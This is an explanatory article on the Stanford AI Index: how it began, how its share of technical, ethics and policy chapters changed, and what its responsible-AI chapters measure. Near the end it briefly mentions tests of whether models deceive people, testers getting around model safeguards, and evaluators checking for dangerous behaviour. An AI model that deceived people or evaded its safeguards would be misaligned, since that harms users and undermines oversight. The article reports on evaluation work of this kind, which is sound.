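# The Stanford AI Index and its growing coverage of responsible AI and policy since 2017

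## What was the AI Index set up to measure?

The AI Index is a yearly report of data about artificial intelligence (AI), including how many research papers appear, how much money investors put into the field and how well AI systems do on tests. Later editions also cover how governments regulate AI. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes the report. A small staff compiles each edition under a steering committee whose members come from universities, companies and nonprofit organisations. The first edition came out in 2017 and the ninth in April 2026. No edition is dated 2020, because the third appeared in December 2019 and the fourth in March 2021.

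The Index's intended readers have hardly changed since the first edition, when MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed them as policymakers, researchers, executives and journalists. Its aims have become more ambitious. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) wanted to help people "develop intuitions" about a complex field and to ground the conversation about AI in data. According to its introduction, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) offers the evidence people need to make informed decisions.

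### Origins in the One Hundred Year Study

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which began at Stanford in December 2014. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, had commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI while president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), the warm response led him to design AI100. The study is to convene a new panel about every five years, for at least a century, to assess the state of AI and its effects on society. The first panel, with 17 members, reported in September 2016 on how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030.

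Five years is a long interval between reports on AI. Grosz and Stone recall that within months of AI100's launch, AI was entering daily life so quickly that the Standing Committee, which directs AI100, had to shorten the schedule for its first report. The committee's discussions in 2015 led to the idea of measuring AI more often. When the Index was launched, Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, said that a continuous set of metrics would supplement the periodic review. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* credits the idea to Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, who also assembled the first steering committee. Its other members were Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, and Jack Clark of OpenAI. They hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager. AI100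 paid part of the cost, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao paid the rest.

Shoham argued that people discussing AI were "flying blind", without the data they needed to judge how much was going on. He made the case more fully in *Towards the AI Index* (Shoham, 2017), an article for *AI Magazine*. He wrote that the attention to AI gave researchers a duty to communicate clearly about their field. The public was asking whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, and also whether it would eliminate jobs, accentuate biases or concentrate knowledge and wealth unfairly. Opinions differed, as one would expect when so much was unknown. Practitioners struggled to keep up with the field, and outsiders found it even harder. Shoham saw this uncertainty as the reason to base the debate on facts, which the Index would supply in an open, not-for-profit form.

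Grosz and Stone gave a similar rationale for AI100's own reports. They cited the philosopher James Moor, who observed that people in ethical arguments mostly agree about values and disagree about the facts. If he is right, better data should narrow many disputes about AI, but only where data on the disputed facts can be collected. The first edition of the AI Index did not directly measure any of the three harms in Shoham's article. Its closest measure was a count of job openings for AI specialists, which shows how fast the field is hiring but not how many other jobs AI displaces.

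Stanford News compared the new Index with gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which track the American economy and stock market. The comparison conveys the Index's ambition, but both of those measures add up amounts of money. Research papers, student enrolments and test scores have no common unit, so from the start the Index was a collection of separate data series, with one experiment in combining them.

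### The 2017 edition

The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), centers on two kinds of measurement, which it describes as the "how much" and "how good" aspects of the field.

The "how much" measures, which the committee called Volume of Activity, covered academia, industry, open-source software and public interest. They included published papers, course enrolment, conference attendance, startups, venture capital, job openings, search terms and mentions in the media. Since 2000, the number of active AI startups had risen 14-fold and venture capital investment had risen sixfold. The number of AI papers published each year had risen ninefold in about twenty years. Shoham acknowledged at the launch that the data leaned heavily towards the United States.

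The "how good" measures, listed under Technical Performance, recorded how well AI systems did tasks such as recognising objects in images, answering questions and proving mathematical theorems. Most relied on benchmarks, which are fixed tests that researchers use to compare systems. In one well-known benchmark, ImageNet, systems label photographs. Shoham and colleagues reported that the error rate on it fell from 28% in 2010 to under 3% in 2016, compared with about 5% for people.

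The 2017 AI Index, the first edition, has 17 pages on activity and eight on technical performance, so calling it a set of progress metrics describes only the smaller part of it. The distinction matters because activity and performance can change independently. For example, investors may put a lot of money into a field whose systems never meet their expectations, and a small group may make a large advance while enrolments stay flat.

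A third part, Derivative Measures, looked at relationships between the trends. It contained the experiment in combining them, an "exploratory" figure called the AI Vibrancy Index, meant to express how lively the field was. The calculation took three series: AI papers published, enrolment in introductory AI and machine-learning courses at Stanford, and venture capital invested in AI startups. Since nobody can add papers to dollars, the committee first normalised each series, dividing every year's value by the value in 2000. It then took the plain average:

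V(t) = ⅓ × [P(t)/P(2000) + E(t)/E(2000) + I(t)/I(2000)]

P stands for papers, E for enrolment, I for investment and t for the year. Every term equals 1 in 2000, so the index starts at 1. As an invented example, if papers had doubled, enrolment had tripled and investment had grown sevenfold by some later year, the index would be (2 + 3 + 7)/3, or 4.

The formula's simplicity creates several problems. Equal weights let the fastest-growing series dominate. In the example, investment alone contributes seven of the twelve points. A series that happened to be low in the base year, 2000, will appear to have grown more in every later year. One university's classes represent all of education. The formula also leaves out performance, so vibrancy could rise for years even if no AI system improved.

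The committee kept the figure, which measured the field's growth over time, in 2018, and then reused its name for a tool that compares countries. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) introduced this Global AI Vibrancy Tool in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* as an interactive website with 34 indicators. They thought a single ranking of countries tempting but "notoriously tricky", and let users set the parameters. The 2021 version covered up to 26 countries and 22 indicators, and the 2026 edition describes a tool for 36 countries.

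The last set of data was a list of cases in which AI had reached or approached human performance. The version that Shoham and colleagues reprinted a year later had eleven achievements up to 2017. Eight were games, from Othello and checkers to Go and poker, and the other three were labelling photographs, transcribing recorded telephone speech and classifying skin cancer. In the skin cancer study, researchers trained a system on 129,450 clinical images and found that it performed about as well as 21 dermatologists. The committee discussed the difficulty of such comparisons in 2017, and in 2018 it warned that success at these narrow tasks was no evidence that a system could generalise to others. Shoham had made the same point at the launch, when he said that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

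### What the first edition left out

In a section called "What's Missing?", the committee listed gaps in the 2017 edition, including the risks that AI poses to society. It hoped that later editions would include metrics on safety, fairness and privacy. The committee attributed its omissions in general to a lack of data and a lack of time, but did not say which applied to societal risk.

Another year of work would fix the shortage of time, but the shortage of data would last until somebody decided what to count and started counting it. For fairness or safety, that was harder than querying a database of papers. Data may have been the real obstacle, since Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) still listed the lack of benchmarks in AI ethics among its main findings. The project does not seem to have left these topics out on purpose, because Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018 that the Index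 would track societal impact as well as activity and technological progress.

The first edition also printed comments from invited experts, several of whom criticized the same weakness. Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist and the first chair of AI100's Standing Committee, asked for measures of how AI affects people. Alan Mackworth, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned that the data easiest to obtain may not be the most informative, and suggested counting regulation. Megan Smith, a former US chief technology officer, and Susan Alzner wrote about who takes part in building AI and whom the data leaves out.

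The committee repeated the exercise in 2018, and one response illustrated Mackworth's warning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised one of the Index's activity metrics, shipments of industrial robots, which an industry federation already counted. Brooks pointed out that most such robots contain little or no AI, so the number shipped is a poor guide to progress in AI. He proposed tracking drones and robotic vacuum cleaners, which do use AI methods. Francesca Rossi of IBM asked for measures of systems that support human decision-makers, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales asked for data on government spending and on military uses, including fully autonomous weapons.

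Some of these critics later helped direct the project. Grosz was on the steering committee by the 2018 edition, and Walsh is a member today.

### The move to Stanford HAI

The title pages of successive editions show the Index passing from its founder to others, and from AI100 to a new institute. Shoham chaired the committee in 2017 and 2018, and by the 2018 edition it had grown from four members to nine, including John Etchemendy, a former provost of Stanford. The 2019 edition lists Perrault first, as report coordinator, though Shoham was still listed as chair. The 2021 edition names Clark and Perrault as co-directors and Shoham as founding director. In January 2026 Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members and named Perrault and Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, as co-chairs. The new members included Altman, who had welcomed the Index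 eight years earlier, as director of AI100. Etchemendy left the committee.

Shoham, Clark and Brynjolfsson remain members, so all four founders are still on the committee. Clark now works for the AI developer Anthropic, and other members list Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs among their affiliations. Stanford HAI calls the Index an independent initiative and argues that neutral measurement matters because organisations with a stake in AI produce much of the data. Its definition of independence evidently allows people from such organisations to help direct the work, as Clark did on the first committee in 2017.

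The Index moved to Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute (HAI) before the institute had formally opened. Stanford dates HAI's founding to 2019, but the suggested citation in the 2018 edition already gives the publisher as Stanford's "Human-Centered AI Initiative", and the acknowledgements describe the Index as an independent project under the AI100 umbrella, "now hosted at" the Human-Centered AI Institute. By 2021 the committee was writing of deepened connections with the institute. Stanford HAI now lists the 2017 launch of the Index as the first of its own milestones, and it also administers AI100, the Index's parent study.

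None of these documents explains the move. AI100's *AI Index* page repeats the 2018 wording almost exactly and adds only that the project looks forward to a continuing relationship with both bodies. Still, two circumstances make the move unsurprising. Etchemendy, who had joined the steering committee by 2018, was also one of HAI's four founders, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Stanford HAI's launch statement also listed studying and forecasting AI's effects on people as a guiding principle, which is close to what Grosz had asked of the Index in 2017. The institute may have taken on the Index for that purpose and then steered it towards society and policy, but neither Stanford HAI nor AI100 says so.

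## How did the mix of technical, ethics and policy content change between editions?

Since 2019, every edition of the AI Index has had a chapter on technical performance, one on ethics and one on policy, though their titles have changed. The table below compares their lengths, using the page numbers in each table of contents and leaving out front matter and appendices. In the 2019 edition, for example, the first chapter starts on page 12 and the appendix on page 182, so the chapters fill 170 pages. The technical performance chapter starts on page 47 and the next chapter on page 71, so technical performance takes up 24 pages, or 14% of the total.

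| Edition | Data pages | Technical performance | Ethics or responsible AI | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 32 | 8 (25%) | none | none |
| 2018 | 51 | 7 (14%) | none | "Recent Government Initiatives": 2 (4%) |
| 2019 | 170 | 24 (14%) | "Societal Considerations": 10 (6%) | "National Strategies and Global AI Vibrancy": 26 (15%) |
| 2021 | 163 | 39 (24%) | "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications": 10 (6%) | "AI Policy and National Strategies": 26 (16%) |
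| 2022 | 183 | 53 (29%) | "Technical AI Ethics": 39 (21%) | "AI Policy and Governance": 24 (13%) |
| 2023 | not counted | one chapter | "Technical AI Ethics" | "Policy and Governance" |
| 2024 | not counted | one chapter | "Responsible AI" | "Policy and Governance" |
| 2025 | not counted | one chapter | "Responsible AI" | "Policy and Governance" |
| 2026 | 373 | 58 (16%) | "Responsible AI": 45 (12%) | "Policy and Governance": 37 (10%) |

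The page shares therefore cover six of the nine editions. The 2022 edition had five chapters. NISO, an American standards body for publishers and libraries, lists eight for 2023 and nine for 2024 in two notices, *In-depth Reading* (2023) and *AI Index Report 2024 Reveals Accelerating Activity* (2024).

### Ethics chapters before 2022

The first ethics chapter, "Societal Considerations", appeared in 2019, two years after the committee had listed safety and fairness among the gaps in its data. Perrault and colleagues took the chapter's main dataset from the consultancy PwC, which gathered 110 documents on AI ethics and kept the 59 that discussed a set of principles. PwC used topic modelling, a statistical technique that finds themes from words that tend to occur together, to identify the ethical challenges each document mentioned. It found 12, including safety, human control and accountability.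 The most common were fairness, transparency, and interpretability and explainability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs).

All 11 documents from technology companies mentioned fairness, but in a survey of large companies cited in the same edition, only 13% reported taking steps against risks to equity and fairness. This suggests that counting stated principles is a poor guide to how companies act, although the two figures cover different groups of companies and do not prove that any company ignored its own principles.

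Only four of the chapter's ten pages deal with ethical challenges, two on the PwC data and two on 3,661 news articles about AI ethics. Another three cover about 160 ways AI could support the United Nations' development goals. Perrault and colleagues acknowledged that the list of 12 challenges left out justice, poverty reduction and inequality, among others. They closed the chapter with questions they could not yet answer, including how to measure the threats AI might pose to society.

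The ethics chapter in Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) also had ten pages, with four kinds of data:

- Researchers at the AI Ethics Lab in Boston counted 117 documents on AI principles from 2015 to 2020.
- The data company NetBase Quid found 3,047 news articles on AI ethics from 2020.
- Brazilian researchers searched the titles of conference papers for words related to ethics. Such papers had become more common since 2015 but were still rare.
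- The Index asked 73 universities about their teaching. Only 18 replied, and seven of those offered stand-alone courses on AI ethics.

All four series count how much people write, publish or teach about ethics. None of them tests an AI system.

In the chapter's introduction, Stanford HAI wrote that the field generally had no ethics benchmarks for relating public debate about technology to the development of the technology itself. The team was "surprised to discover how little data there is" and mentioned one exception, a face recognition study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that focused on bias, which was included in the technical performance chapter.

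The shortage of data probably limited what the Index could give its readers. In 2020 the Index surveyed more than 140 of them, who mainly asked it to improve its coverage of technical performance, its data on diversity and ethics, and its comparisons between countries. In the next edition, the technical chapter grew from 24 pages to 39 and diversity got its own 16-page chapter, but the ethics chapter did not grow.

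The Index's ethics content almost quadrupled in 2022, when it began to report measurements of bias and toxicity in AI models. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, co-directors Clark and Perrault gave two reasons why ethical issues were becoming more prominent. AI systems were coming into wide use, which is when people tend to care more about a technology's ethics. Larger and more capable systems also had more potential to cause ethical concern.

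### From a two-page list to a policy chapter

Policy coverage began in 2018, a year before ethics coverage. Shoham and colleagues added two pages called "Recent Government Initiatives", which they described as a qualitative metric and a simplified overview. The list has columns for the United States, China and Europe, the last of which covers the European Union, France and the United Kingdom. Most entries are plans and budgets, such as a British programme worth £950 million and China's 2017 plan to become the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2018 edition also counted mentions of AI by governments, but placed them under public interest, next to the tone of media coverage.

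In 2019, Perrault and colleagues replaced the list with a chapter on national strategies. PwC again used software to extract themes, this time from several dozen strategy documents. Academic partnerships appeared in 94% of them and AI governance in over 42%, but consumer protection and fairness in only 2%. The sample included only documents written in or translated into English, and the Index was still collecting strategies that covered Latin America, Africa and Central Asia.

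Only 15 of the 26 pages in the 2019 chapter, or 9% of the edition, cover policy. The other 11 explain the Global AI Vibrancy Tool or print its scores for eight countries in areas such as papers, patents and investment.

The 2021 chapter was almost entirely about policy. Stanford HAI summarised national strategies one by one, and found that more than 30 countries and regions had followed Canada, which published the first in 2017. It added sections on international cooperation and US government spending, and moved mentions of AI in legislatures into this chapter from the 2019 chapter on public perception. In 2022 it dropped the strategy summaries and the section on international cooperation, and added a count of laws.

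Stanford HAI explained the growing policy coverage partly by demand. It included the 2021 strategy summaries because readers wanted to compare countries. The 2022 chapter opens with the observation that governing AI had become a priority for many governments. Stanford HAI also argued in 2021 that policymakers already knew about the ethical concerns but would find it easier "to manage what they can measure".

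The Index had held a workshop on this theme, "Measurement in AI Policy: Opportunities and Challenges", on October 30, 2019. More than 150 experts from industry and universities discussed the problems of measuring AI, and the Index published a report on the discussions in autumn 2020. Perrault and colleagues presented the workshop as part of an effort to avoid bias and seek input from many communities. It dealt more with the data that policy needs than with data about policy. It also took place almost a year after the 2018 list came out, so it cannot explain why the Index started to cover policy.

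The 2026 edition adds a framework for analysing AI sovereignty, or a country's control over its own AI. In their opening message, the co-chairs of Stanford HAI's steering committee describe governments moving in different directions during 2025. The EU AI Act's first prohibitions took effect, while the United States moved towards deregulation. Japan, South Korea and Italy each passed a national AI law. More than half of the newly adopted national strategies came from developing countries.

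### How the Index counts laws

For the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI searched the laws that the national legislatures of 25 countries had passed since 2016. It found 55 whose title or text contained the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the relevant language. The yearly total rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021. The United States passed the most over the whole period, with 13.

This is good evidence that legislators were writing about AI more often. It is much weaker evidence about regulation, because a law needs to mention AI only once to be counted. Stanford HAI's own examples include a Canadian budget act that authorised 125 million dollars for a research institute to support a national AI strategy, and a British spending act with a provision on using AI to improve exam marking. Each adds one to the total, as would a law banning a whole class of AI systems or a law loosening the rules on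 AI. The count therefore cannot distinguish between the opposite directions that the co-chairs described in 2026.

The method also leaves out a lot of regulation, including any law that governs automated decisions without using the phrase "artificial intelligence". The 2022 count covers only national legislatures, so it also excludes EU legislation, US state laws and government agencies' rules. The Index covers some of these separately. It has reported on bills in US states since 2022, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) also tracks US agencies. Some of these agencies, including the Department of Energy, issued their first AI-related regulations in 2023.

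According to Future of Work Hub's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023), the Index widened its tracking of legislation from 25 countries in 2022 to 127 in 2023. A higher total than in earlier editions could therefore partly reflect the extra countries.

Far more AI bills are proposed in the US than become law. Members of Congress proposed one AI-related bill in 2015 and 130 in 2021, but only three of the 130, about 2%, became law. State legislatures passed a larger share, 26 of 131 bills in 2021, or one in five. The highlights of the same chapter give the state rate as one in 50, which is the federal rate and appears to be a mistake.

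Mentions of AI are a still weaker sign of lawmaking. In the 2021 edition, Stanford HAI reported that mentions in US congressional records had more than tripled from the 2017–2018 Congress to the 2019–2020 Congress. Half of the later mentions (243) were reports by the Congressional Research Service, which provides background research to members. The rest were 173 pieces of legislation and 70 committee reports. Counts from different countries are also hard to compare, because the Index counted each event in which the term came up in the American proceedings but each remark in Britain and Canada.

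Keyword searches can distort spending figures even more. The 2021 edition put the US Department of Defense's research budget for AI at $5.0 billion, the combined request of 305 programmes whose descriptions mentioned AI or machine learning. The department's own figure was $841 million. Stanford HAI explained that a programme to use AI in drones might include the cost of the drones.

The Index now uses these counts to compare countries, despite their weaknesses. The 2019 plan for the Vibrancy Tool had headings for national strategies and threats but no indicators under either. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) lists three policy indicators: whether a country has a national AI strategy, how many AI laws it has passed, and how often its legislature mentions AI. A country can therefore score higher on these indicators by passing more laws, regardless of what the laws do.

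### Shift or addition?

Between 2019 and 2026, the AI Index expanded its ethics and policy chapters without shrinking its technical chapter. The technical chapter grew from 24 pages to 58, the ethics chapter from 10 to 45, and the policy chapter from 26 to 37, while the edition as a whole more than doubled in length.

Ethics and policy together took up 21% of the data pages in 2019 and 22% in 2026, while the share for technical performance rose from 14% to 16%. Leaving the Vibrancy Tool out of the 2019 policy chapter lowers the combined ethics and policy share for that year to 15%. On that count, ethics and policy coverage grew somewhat, without displacing technical performance.

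The evidence for a shift is stronger if the comparison starts in 2017, when the Index had no ethics or policy chapter and technical performance filled a quarter of the report. But the technical share has fluctuated since then, dropping to 14% in 2018, rising to 29% in 2022 and then falling again.

The 2022 edition comes closest to a real shift toward ethics and policy, which together reached 34%, but the technical share also peaked that year. The space came from other subjects, which shrank from 110 pages in 2019 to 67 in 2022. Coverage of the economy and education, for example, fell from 56 pages in two chapters to 33 in one.

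Other subjects regained share after 2022. The 2026 edition has 190 more data pages than the 2022 edition, but only 24 of those are in the technical, ethics and policy chapters. The rest are in chapters on research, the economy, education, science, medicine and public opinion. As a result, the ethics chapter's share of data pages fell from 21% to 12%, even though it grew by six pages.

Some subjects lost their own chapters. The 2019 edition had a chapter on autonomous systems, which included data on autonomous weapons, a subject Walsh had asked for a year earlier. The 2021 edition had no such chapter. Diversity had its own chapter in 2021, 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026, when the report covered gender gaps among AI researchers under research and development.

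Page counts are a rough measure of the mix of content, because a page may hold one large chart or several paragraphs, and the design changed between editions. The shares also depend on where the chapters are divided. In 2018, the three pages on human-level performance were outside the technical section, and including them would raise its share from 14% to 20%. Ethics or policy coverage could also have peaked between 2023 and 2025, for which the counts are missing.

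The lists of main findings, which show what the editors chose to emphasise, also gave ethics and policy more prominence in 2022 than in 2026. Three of the eight findings in 2022 were about ethics or legislation. In 2026, one of the 15 was about responsible AI, another was about national AI policy, and a third dealt partly with trust in governments to regulate AI.

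## What do the ethics and responsible-AI chapters measure, and how do they treat catastrophic risk?

### Bias, toxicity and truthfulness

The Index's early ethics chapters counted documents, news articles and university courses. In *Technical AI Ethics*, Ngo and Sakhaee (2022) examined the AI systems themselves. Helen Ngo was a research engineer at the AI company Cohere, and Ellie Sakhaee worked at Microsoft. They described harms from systems already in use, including face recognition that discriminated by race and hiring software that discriminated by gender. In Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index* (2022), an article about that year's edition, Ngo argued for measuring "the shortcomings of AI systems alongside their increased capabilities".

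Most of the chapter concerns language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. One test of bias, StereoSet, shows whether a model rates stereotypes as more likely than statements that contradict them. Another, Winogender, shows whether a model correctly identifies whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about, for example, a therapist and a teenager. For truthfulness, the chapter uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. When researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

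Ngo and Sakhaee acknowledged weaknesses in these tests. Some StereoSet examples express no harmful stereotype, and others confuse countries with races. A good Winogender score means only that the model showed no bias on that test.

Their lead finding was that language models had become more capable but also more biased. As evidence, they reported that a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) showed 29% more "elicited toxicity" than a 117-million-parameter model they described as the state of the art in 2018.

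The larger model was Gopher, which DeepMind presented in December 2021. DeepMind's researchers gave models of several sizes the opening of a text to continue. A tool called the Perspective API then estimated whether each continuation was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a conversation. Each model's score was its probability of producing a toxic continuation. The 29% appears to be a relative increase. As a hypothetical example, if the smaller model had produced toxic text after 31 of 100 prompts, the larger one would have done so after 40.

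Some of the prompts were themselves toxic, so the figure does not measure how often an ordinary user would have encountered toxic text. The underlying chart compares different sizes of DeepMind's own model, so the smaller model seems to have been a stand-in for the systems of 2018 rather than one of them.

Training data affected toxicity more than model size did. Models trained on unfiltered text scored between 0.71 and 0.90 on two measures of toxicity that run from 0 to 1, while a model trained on filtered web text scored 0.25 or less. But in one study, detoxifying models made them worse at handling African American English, probably because the people who labelled the training examples had often mistaken it for toxic language.

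Larger models also did better on Winogender. Results on TruthfulQA conflicted, since larger versions of Gopher were more truthful but larger versions of GPT-3 were not. "More biased" was therefore too broad a summary of the chapter's evidence. Another highlight overstated a result for CLIP, an image model. It reported that CLIP had misclassified pictures of Black people as nonhuman at over twice the rate of any other race, but the rates in the text are 14% and 7.6%, a ratio of about 1.8.

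In the next edition, *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) added a section on incidents in which AI had caused harm or controversy, and new measures of bias in models that handle both images and text. According to the summary in Stanford HAI's *Technical AI Ethics* (2023), language models that did better on certain fairness benchmarks tended to have worse gender bias. The summary also reported that 11 of 16 datasets for automated fact-checking relied on evidence that did not exist when the claims first appeared. A system could do well on such a dataset and still fail on a new claim.

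### Responsible AI and its missing benchmarks

In 2024, the Index renamed the chapter and widened its scope. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, explained that AI was becoming part of education, finance and healthcare, where it could influence critical decisions, and that the AI community had become more concerned with assessing its effects. Anka Reuel, who also wrote the 2025 chapter, organised the subject into four areas:

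- Privacy and data governance cover people's control over their personal data and the rules organisations follow when they handle data.
- Transparency and explainability cover what developers disclose about their systems and how understandable those systems are.
- Security and safety cover attacks on AI systems, misuse of them, and dangers from the systems themselves.
- Fairness means avoiding discrimination and considering the needs of everyone a system affects.

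Reuel then checked which tests five developers had reported for their main models. Most had reported several of the same tests of general ability, but their tests of responsibility overlapped less. At most three of the five reported TruthfulQA, and at most two reported any of the four tests of toxicity or bias. Mistral AI reported none of these five tests, although all the developers mentioned internal testing. Reuel suggested that older tests might have become too easy, that new ones arrived without reporting standards, or that developers might publish only flattering results. In any case, a buyer could not use the published results to compare the models' safety.

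The gap has since grown, at least on the tests that the Index follows. The 2025 and 2026 editions list the same nine responsibility benchmarks, and each covers seven leading models, for 63 possible results per edition. *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2025) shows that developers had reported 17 of them. *Responsible AI* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which covers newer models, shows five. Some developers may have moved to newer tests that the unchanged list would miss. Even so, the figures seem to conflict with the 2026 highlight that responsible AI benchmarking "is increasing", unless that refers to the number of benchmarks available.

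The 2025 edition added two new safety benchmarks. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, averages five tests. AIR-Bench draws its list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies, and measures how often a model refuses risky requests. Refusal rates ranged from 25% to 91%. The 2026 edition added AILuminate, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. Most models did well on it in normal use but worse when testers tried to get around their safeguards.

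HELM Safety may already be losing its usefulness. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI warned that the suite may be too coarse to distinguish between them.

### Counting incidents

The chapters' simplest measure of harm is a count of AI incidents. The 2023 edition took its count from a repository called AIAAIC, where recorded incidents increased 26-fold between 2012 and 2021, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023). Since 2024 the Index has mainly used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, so the 2023 figures are not comparable with later ones.

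The database recorded 123 incidents in 2023, 32.3% more than in 2022. Reuel attributed the rise to wider use of AI and greater awareness of misuse. She cautioned that tracking improves as awareness grows, so earlier incidents may be underreported. If so, better reporting accounts for part of the increase.

Later additions to the database also affect the growth rate. The 2025 edition reported 233 incidents for 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies about 149 for 2023. The earlier edition had reported 123, so the database's editors had evidently added about 26 cases from 2023 after it came out. With the original 123 as the baseline, the increase would have been 89%.

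The AI Incident Database's latest count is 362 incidents for 2025, 55% more than the 233 for 2024. But the total depends heavily on the method. The 2026 edition also cites a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which automatically searches news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. The database relies on human editors, who produce better records but work more slowly and favour English-language media.

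Both sources show a steep rise, so one database's recording practices are unlikely to explain the whole trend. A survey of business leaders by the Index and the consultancy McKinsey had more mixed results. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but half of those affected in 2025 had three to five incidents, up from 30%. None of these totals shows whether AI has become more dangerous per use. They also don't account for severity, since a fake shopping website and a death each count as one incident.

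### Transparency and trade-offs

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate project that the AI Index cites, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, largely because developers gave the project information they had not published before. It then fell to 40 in 2025, which Stanford HAI presented as evidence that "AI companies grew less transparent".

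Most of the fall came from changes in which developers the project scored. The average for the nine developers scored in both 2024 and 2025 fell by about six points, from 55 to 49, while the full average fell by 18. The project dropped the top scorer of 2024, the open model StarCoder with 85, and added xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. Seven of the nine developers still scored lower in 2025, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral AI, which fell from 55 to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95. The project also changed its scoring categories, so even the nine-developer comparison is imperfect.

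The 2026 edition added a section on trade-offs, where improving a system in one respect makes it worse in another. In one study, researchers trained models to analyse faces and then tried to improve fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness one at a time. To protect privacy, they added random noise during training so that nobody could identify individuals from the model. This lowered accuracy by up to 33 percentage points and also reduced fairness and explainability.

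In a second study, several hospitals jointly trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from medical scans. Stronger privacy protection reduced its accuracy by 14.8 points, and the loss was larger for hospitals with less data.

Some methods involve much smaller trade-offs. In the face study, training on more varied images made the models more robust and more accurate, with only small losses in privacy and fairness. In the hospital study, encryption kept fairness more stable than noise did, but needed two to three times as much computing power. The trade-offs therefore depend on the method, and spending more on computing can reduce some of them. Both studies tested specialised systems, so they provide little evidence about the size of the trade-offs in general-purpose models.

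The edition admits that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time "does not exist". In 2017, the Index's founders had hoped for metrics on fairness and privacy. The problem is partly inherent, because a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one, but developers also rarely publish comparable results.

Stanford HAI partly filled the gap on privacy and fairness with country scores based on a survey of researchers in 138 countries, which ended in February 2024. The scores reflect laws, government programmes and the work of civil society groups. Readers can learn little from them about whether the AI systems people use are private or fair, which Ngo and Sakhaee had set out to measure.

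### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The 2022 chapter centres on bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and its measures do not address this possibility. Reuel addressed it in the 2024 chapter by including "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems" in her definition of security and safety, and by making extreme risks the subject of one of the chapter's nine highlights.

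According to the highlight, these risks are difficult to analyse. Reuel described a substantial debate over whether to focus on immediate harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, or potential existential threats. She wrote that it had become hard to tell which claims had a scientific basis and should inform policy, and that the contrast between "tangible" short-term risks and "theoretical" existential ones made this harder.

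There is a good case for this caution, because the Index reports data and AI has caused no catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Estimates of the probability depend on assumptions about future systems that experts dispute. If the Index printed one beside its counts of papers and laws, readers might give it the same weight. Surveys are easier to report, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) introduced a chapter on public opinion, but surveys can only measure how many people fear a catastrophe, not its likelihood.

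The counterargument is that a risk can be partly measured before any harm occurs. Nuclear engineers, for example, test a plant's components and work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. Researchers can similarly test whether an AI system could help someone make a weapon, or whether it deceives people. Reuel's own chapter featured a benchmark for deception and unethical behaviour.

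Calling a risk "theoretical" also leaves out how severe the outcome would be, which policymakers need to consider along with its probability. An index that records only past harms would show no catastrophic risk until after the first catastrophe.

The objection applies more strongly to the highlight than to the chapter as a whole. In the section on security and safety, Reuel wrote that nobody could guarantee that extreme risks would never materialise, and concluded that society needed to address present risks and monitor future ones. She reasonably found the overall probability hard to analyse, but that did not justify leaving out the evidence that such monitoring would use.

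The 2025 edition contains some of that evidence. Its table of benchmarks includes WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and Cybench, which tests hacking skills. The table shows only whether developers reported a result, not the score. HELM Safety includes requests for help with chemical weapons, but it measures whether a model refuses, and a model that refuses may still have the knowledge. Its overall score averages results on these requests with those on social bias tests, so it does not show how a model handles the most dangerous requests.

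Reuel also mentioned METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. She noted that they assess only some models and that other researchers cannot widely check their findings.

The 2025 AI Index dropped the highlight on extreme risks. Its short definition of safety also changed, from the dangers of advanced AI to the "monitoring and management of safety-critical AI systems". This may have been ordinary editing, because the safety section still listed potential risks from advanced systems.

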